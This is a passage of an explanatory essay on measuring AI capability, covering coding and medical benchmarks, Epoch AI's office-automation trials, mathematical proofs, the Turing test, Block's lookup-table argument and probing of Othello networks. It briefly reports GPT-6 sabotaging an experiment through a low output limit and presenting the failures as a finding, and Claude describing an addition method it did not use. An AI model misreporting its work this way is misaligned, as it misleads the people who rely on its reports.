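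A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, tries to include the maintainers' standards. The company Cognition built it with more than 20 maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours on the tasks and wrote rubrics for judging whether they would accept a solution (AI Beat, 2026). Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified but 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5.

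The 66-point gap isn't entirely due to code quality, because the FrontierCode tasks are also harder. METR's comparison is cleaner because maintainers and automated tests judged the same fixes. FrontierCode is more useful for comparing current models, which are hard to tell apart on SWE-bench Verified when they score close to 100%.

### When a person uses the model

The outcome can also depend on the person using the model. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, studied this with other colleagues in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with medical symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 members of the British public what might be wrong and what the person should do, choosing from options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control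 group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. The conversations show some of the reasons. Users often left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they didn't always include it in their answer. Two users described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

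Some rough arithmetic shows how a very accurate model can lead to poor results. Suppose a user gives the model enough information 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and the user accepts the suggestion half the time. The user will be right in

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 33%

of cases. Making the model perfect would raise this to only 35%. These figures are invented, but they show why an exam score is a poor guide here. An exam question supplies all the relevant symptoms, so it tests only the middle step.

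The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated users did better than the real ones and were a poor guide to how real people would do. The study itself differed from real life because the participants were acting out a scenario and weren't ill. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with people to show that, because a higher exam score would not be enough.

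### Trying to automate an office

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

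Epoch would hand over a task only if a model scored 100% on it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the model could take over 65% of the work. If an employee had submitted any of these results, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who didn't check the work could have published a false result.

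The score also leaves out some of what models can do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep dropping tasks that models can do well, the average will understate how much of the work models can do.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again no model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

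Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 scored 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 also did no better on these tasks than GPT-6 did in October, although its index score was higher. If the tasks were comparable both times, OpenAI's models improved on benchmarks without getting better at this kind of work.

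Across the full range from very weak to very strong models, the index probably still predicts quite well which of two models will be more useful in an office. But models near the top differ little on the index, so differences in their working habits can matter more. Six models are also too few to measure the link precisely. With six, a correlation has to be above about .81 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

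Other tests of real work produce different results because they sample different work. On OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks from many occupations, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of complete freelance projects that a model does at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score was 2.5% when the index came out and has since risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Many of the projects involve architecture, animation or audio, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well a model could help a firm with written reports.

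Which model ranks first also depends on the tasks tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. A small test on an employer's own tasks is therefore more useful to that employer than a large test on someone else's, provided it has enough tasks to average out luck.

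### Mathematics

In mathematics, high test scores have recently coincided with success outside the test. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that mathematicians wrote for AI systems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, as the newsletter Latent Space reported at the model's launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems.

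More results followed that autumn. An OpenAI system produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that another system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work.

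Nobody had a solution to these problems that could have leaked into the training data, and a computer can check each step of a proof. The new results therefore make it unlikely that the high FrontierMath scores were mainly due to contamination or shortcuts.

The match still falls short of a full test of criterion validity. Some of the proofs came from systems other than the one that scored 97.6%. Companies also announce their successes, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many conjectures their models failed to prove. The proofs show that AI systems can do original mathematics at a very high level, but not how often a given model will solve the problems mathematicians bring to it.

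Many FrontierMath problems contained errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch's audit raised the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. The faulty version had therefore ranked the models roughly correctly but understated their performance.

### What mathematics shows about other abilities

Mathematical research is in one way unusually similar to a mathematics test. The conjecture states exactly what the solver has to prove, and whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In Epoch's office, a model has to work out from a few examples what a good graphic looks like, and in the medical study it had to find out what the user hadn't mentioned. Proving a theorem requires neither skill, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a model has them.

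The best models' results support this. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes a similar imbalance in its successor, GPT-6.2. He writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, but it fits GPT-6's lower score on Epoch's software index.

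Over a longer period, models have improved at mathematics and other work together. The share of freelance projects that the best model could complete rose about sixfold while models also got much better at mathematics. Some of the abilities that make models better at proofs, such as keeping a long argument consistent, probably help with other work too. But the two could also have improved together because developers trained newer models more heavily on both. A mathematics score is therefore a reasonable sign of a model's generation, but a poor basis for choosing between two models of the same generation for other work.

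## Can evidence from inside a model settle what its answers leave open?

Test scores, office work and new proofs are all evidence about what AI systems produce. Some philosophers argue that such evidence can never establish intelligence by itself, because an unintelligent process might produce the same answers. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the mathematician Alan Turing, makes the best-known case for judging machines by their behaviour.

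### The Turing test

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. In the usual modern version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

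In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test 1,023 times with students and paid online participants. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and usually replies in fewer than five words. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators weren't just guessing.

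| System | Interrogator chose the machine as human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

The first four systems met Turing's 70% standard, about 25 years later than he expected. GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than the standard required, with interrogators choosing it over the real person nearly three times out of four.

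The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model, so the test depends heavily on things other than intelligence. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. A machine can therefore do better by hiding what it knows. Turing seems to have foreseen this, since the witness in one of his sample exchanges takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong by 100.

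Jones and Bergen reply that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. They still conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine is and only indirectly how intelligent it is.

### Block's machine

A longer test with harder questions would fix some of these problems, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that no test of conversation could be enough to establish intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds a conversation that starts with A and prints the next sentence, B. When the interrogator then types C, the machine finds a conversation that starts with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence. It replies sensibly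 to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

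The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a test such a machine could pass. If speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, a machine that can store C bits can cover a conversation of at most

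t = log₂(C) / 16.7 seconds

Each extra second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. Even if the machine could store one bit in the smallest physically meaningful volume, it would last about 27 seconds. A bigger machine wouldn't help, because signals would take too long to cross it. A machine a mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. Shieber concludes that the objection to the Turing test fails.

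Block had replied in advance that his machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" means "able to converse sensibly", an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute the definition. He adds that anyone who rules out the table because of its size has accepted that the internal process matters. These replies work against a definition of intelligence, but not against someone who uses conversation only as evidence, since evidence has to exclude only the explanations that could be true in our world.

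Another reply grants that such a table could exist but denies that it must be unintelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, supposes that researchers have written a program that works like a human mind. Programmers often speed up software by calculating results in advance and storing them. If an automatic tool did this thoroughly enough, it would turn the program into Block's table without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that whoever would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. His argument shows that we can't deny mental states to every possible table, but it gives no reason to attribute them to one that people wrote by hand.

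A lookup table is practical for a benchmark, because the answers to a few thousand questions would fit on a phone. A model that has memorised a quarter of a test works like Block's machine on that quarter. New problems rule out memorised answers as the explanation, as they did for the recent proofs in mathematics. Many processes between a table of answers and human thought remain possible, and evidence from inside the model can help to tell them apart.

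### Reading a network and editing it

A neural network turns an input into an answer through several layers of calculation. Researchers call the numbers it calculates along the way its activations. They can train a small program, called a probe, to read some fact from the activations. They can also change the activations and see whether the network's answer changes to match.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the first method with a story. During a game of Othello, a player hears a crow calling out moves that are nearly always legal. The player later finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The crow seems to be using the seeds to follow the game, but they could also be a record it never consults. Moving a seed would settle the question, because if the next call fits the altered grid, the crow is using the seeds.

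In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) carried out both steps on a small network. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained the network to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but on new games the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. In another run, they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible openings. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

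They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results, while a nonlinear probe can do further calculation. The table shows the lowest error rate each kind achieved in any layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Illegal moves | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
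|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Finding information about the board in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. In the first row, a probe could identify about three-quarters of the squares from an untrained network, even though nearly all of that network's moves were illegal. The activations contained information about the board because the moves were the network's input, but the network wasn't using that information to follow the rules. The difference between the last two columns raises another doubt, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* warns, a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board from a record of the moves.

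Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its internal record of the board by editing that record. Suppose it is black's turn and a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the researchers change the activations so that the probe reads the white disc as black, the move is no longer legal in the edited position unless it traps discs in another direction. A network that uses this record should then stop predicting the move.

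In 1,000 such tests, the researchers counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it included. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Recall can't explain this, because no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

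Later work removed most of the doubt about the probe. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. "Mine" refers to the player whose turn it is, so black discs are "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading on every move, which a weighted sum can't do. The first researchers missed the simpler representation because they had looked for black and white. Information may therefore still be there when a probe finds nothing.

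### Following the board in some games only

An edit shows that a network uses some information in the cases tested, but not that it always does so. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe an earlier study of a network trained on championship games. The same moves are legal however players reach a given board, but the network would predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can choose legal moves, and researchers can read the board from its internal state, even though it is probably relying on memorised patterns. A network trained on random games passed the same tests, so the difference came from the training data.

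Cao and colleagues studied the network trained on random games and tested whether its activations show when a move breaks the rules. They measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next and compared this with the usual shift at that point in a game. Their measure was higher for a random illegal move than for a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best of several ways of recoding the activations raised this to about 75%. The result is useful for detecting errors, but Cao and colleagues say it is only a correlation. They haven't yet edited the activations to see whether the network then breaks a particular rule.

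Two networks, or two parts of one, can also store information in forms that look different but work alike. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports an experiment with networks trained on a mixture of Othello and variants of it. The researchers took the pattern of activations that represents a disc in the ordinary game and added it to the activations during a variant:

h′ = h + γw

Here h is the original activations, w is the pattern and γ sets the strength of the edit. For one variant, the pattern from ordinary Othello was only moderately similar to the variant's own, but it changed the network's predictions about as accurately as the variant's own pattern did. Anyone who compared only the patterns would have underestimated how much the two games shared.

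Even when researchers agree on what a network does, they can describe it differently. Li and colleagues called the network's record of the board an emergent world representation. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that traced parts of the same kind of network, including one that changes the colour of trapped discs after a trapping move. Its title says the network "learned a bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. Both descriptions could be right, since many narrow rules might together keep an accurate record of the board. Which description matters depends on whether the rules still work in unusual games.

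### Adding numbers and predicting orbits

Evidence from inside a language model can also show that it reached a correct answer by a different method from the one it describes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of activations estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

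Claude's answer was correct, and it correctly explained how to add, but the explanation didn't describe what Claude had done. This is a reason to be cautious about the rules that models state for ARC puzzles, although o3's rules usually matched its grids, even when the grids were wrong. The tracing doesn't show that Claude can't add. To find out how far its method works, a researcher would have to test it on other sums, ideally ones where the rough estimate is likely to be wrong.

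A model's internal calculations are hard to interpret, so another approach is to study how the model learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has also learned Newton's laws. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and a planet:

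F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

The researchers trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could predict orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the exact force on a planet and had it predict other forces. A few examples should have been enough if the network had already learned something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. The formulas the researchers fitted to those predictions made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

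They tested networks trained on Othello in a similar way. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled games and had it label others, then repeated this with new labels. Two measures summarise the results:

R = P(same label | same board)

D = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

A network that generalises by board should give two games the same label when they lead to the same board, so R should be 1. Random labels on different boards match half the time, so D should be about 0.5. A network that labels every game 1 also gets R = 1, but its D is 0, so the researchers need both measures. They found that the networks tended to generalise by which moves were legal next rather than by the board.

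This result and those of the editing experiments can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. A network may work out the board to find the legal moves, then rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns a new task. Editing tests what the network uses for the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues test what it carries over to another.

The orbit experiment is good evidence that accurate predictions don't require Newton's law, but weaker evidence that networks of this kind can't learn it, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Each planet therefore followed a simple orbit around its sun that could be predicted from Kepler's geometry, so training didn't require the network to work out forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that forces fail to emerge inside such a network even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and looks for the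 cause in the assumptions built into the network's design. Training on systems in which planets noticeably disturb each other's orbits would be a fairer test of whether prediction alone can lead a network to Newton's law.

### Does the mechanism have to be humanlike?

It would be odd to say that Claude can't add just because it adds differently from most people, by combining a rough estimate with a separate last digit. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of denying that a model is genuinely competent merely because it solves a problem differently from people.

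Block would agree, though people often take him to require a humanlike process. He imagines Martians who talk, write and trade with us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says that calling them unintelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument excludes at least one kind of process, looking up other people's replies in a table, but allows many others. Turing had also suggested that machines might think very differently from us. He saw that such a machine could fail his test, but thought this didn't matter if a machine passed.

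Humanlike mechanisms matter more for predicting where a model will fail. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks how a system that outperforms people on advanced mathematics can fail at elementary problems, or answer a question but struggle when it is reworded. Such failures are evidence against assuming that abilities found together in people also occur together in a model, but they aren't evidence against the model having some of those abilities.

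In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say this conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric bias. According to the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), part of their case is that Turing would have been satisfied with today's systems, which can do many of the intelligent things that people do and aren't limited to one kind of problem.

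The blog post objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. The difference affects what evidence they need. A person with no long-term memory can still have general intelligence, but a system with the same gap would score below full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a reply in *Nature*, raises the concern that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching instead of real cognition. Another objection is that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes, because developers built the models and know that the models learned by predicting text.

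The concern about pattern matching is reasonable for any single test, as the shortcuts in image benchmarks showed. But we can't tell what a network learned just from how it was trained. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, and the edits show that it learned to use a record of the board.

Internal evidence is most useful when the rival explanations predict different results inside the network. It can show whether a network uses the board to choose its moves, or whether Claude carried the one when adding. Researchers have answered such questions for small networks and for short calculations in larger models, but a long proof by a 2026 model would be much harder to trace. Even a complete trace would not settle whether the process was intelligent unless people agreed on which processes count. Block said his machine lacked a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps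 to do with learning and abstract principles of problem solving, but he wished he could say more about what it was.
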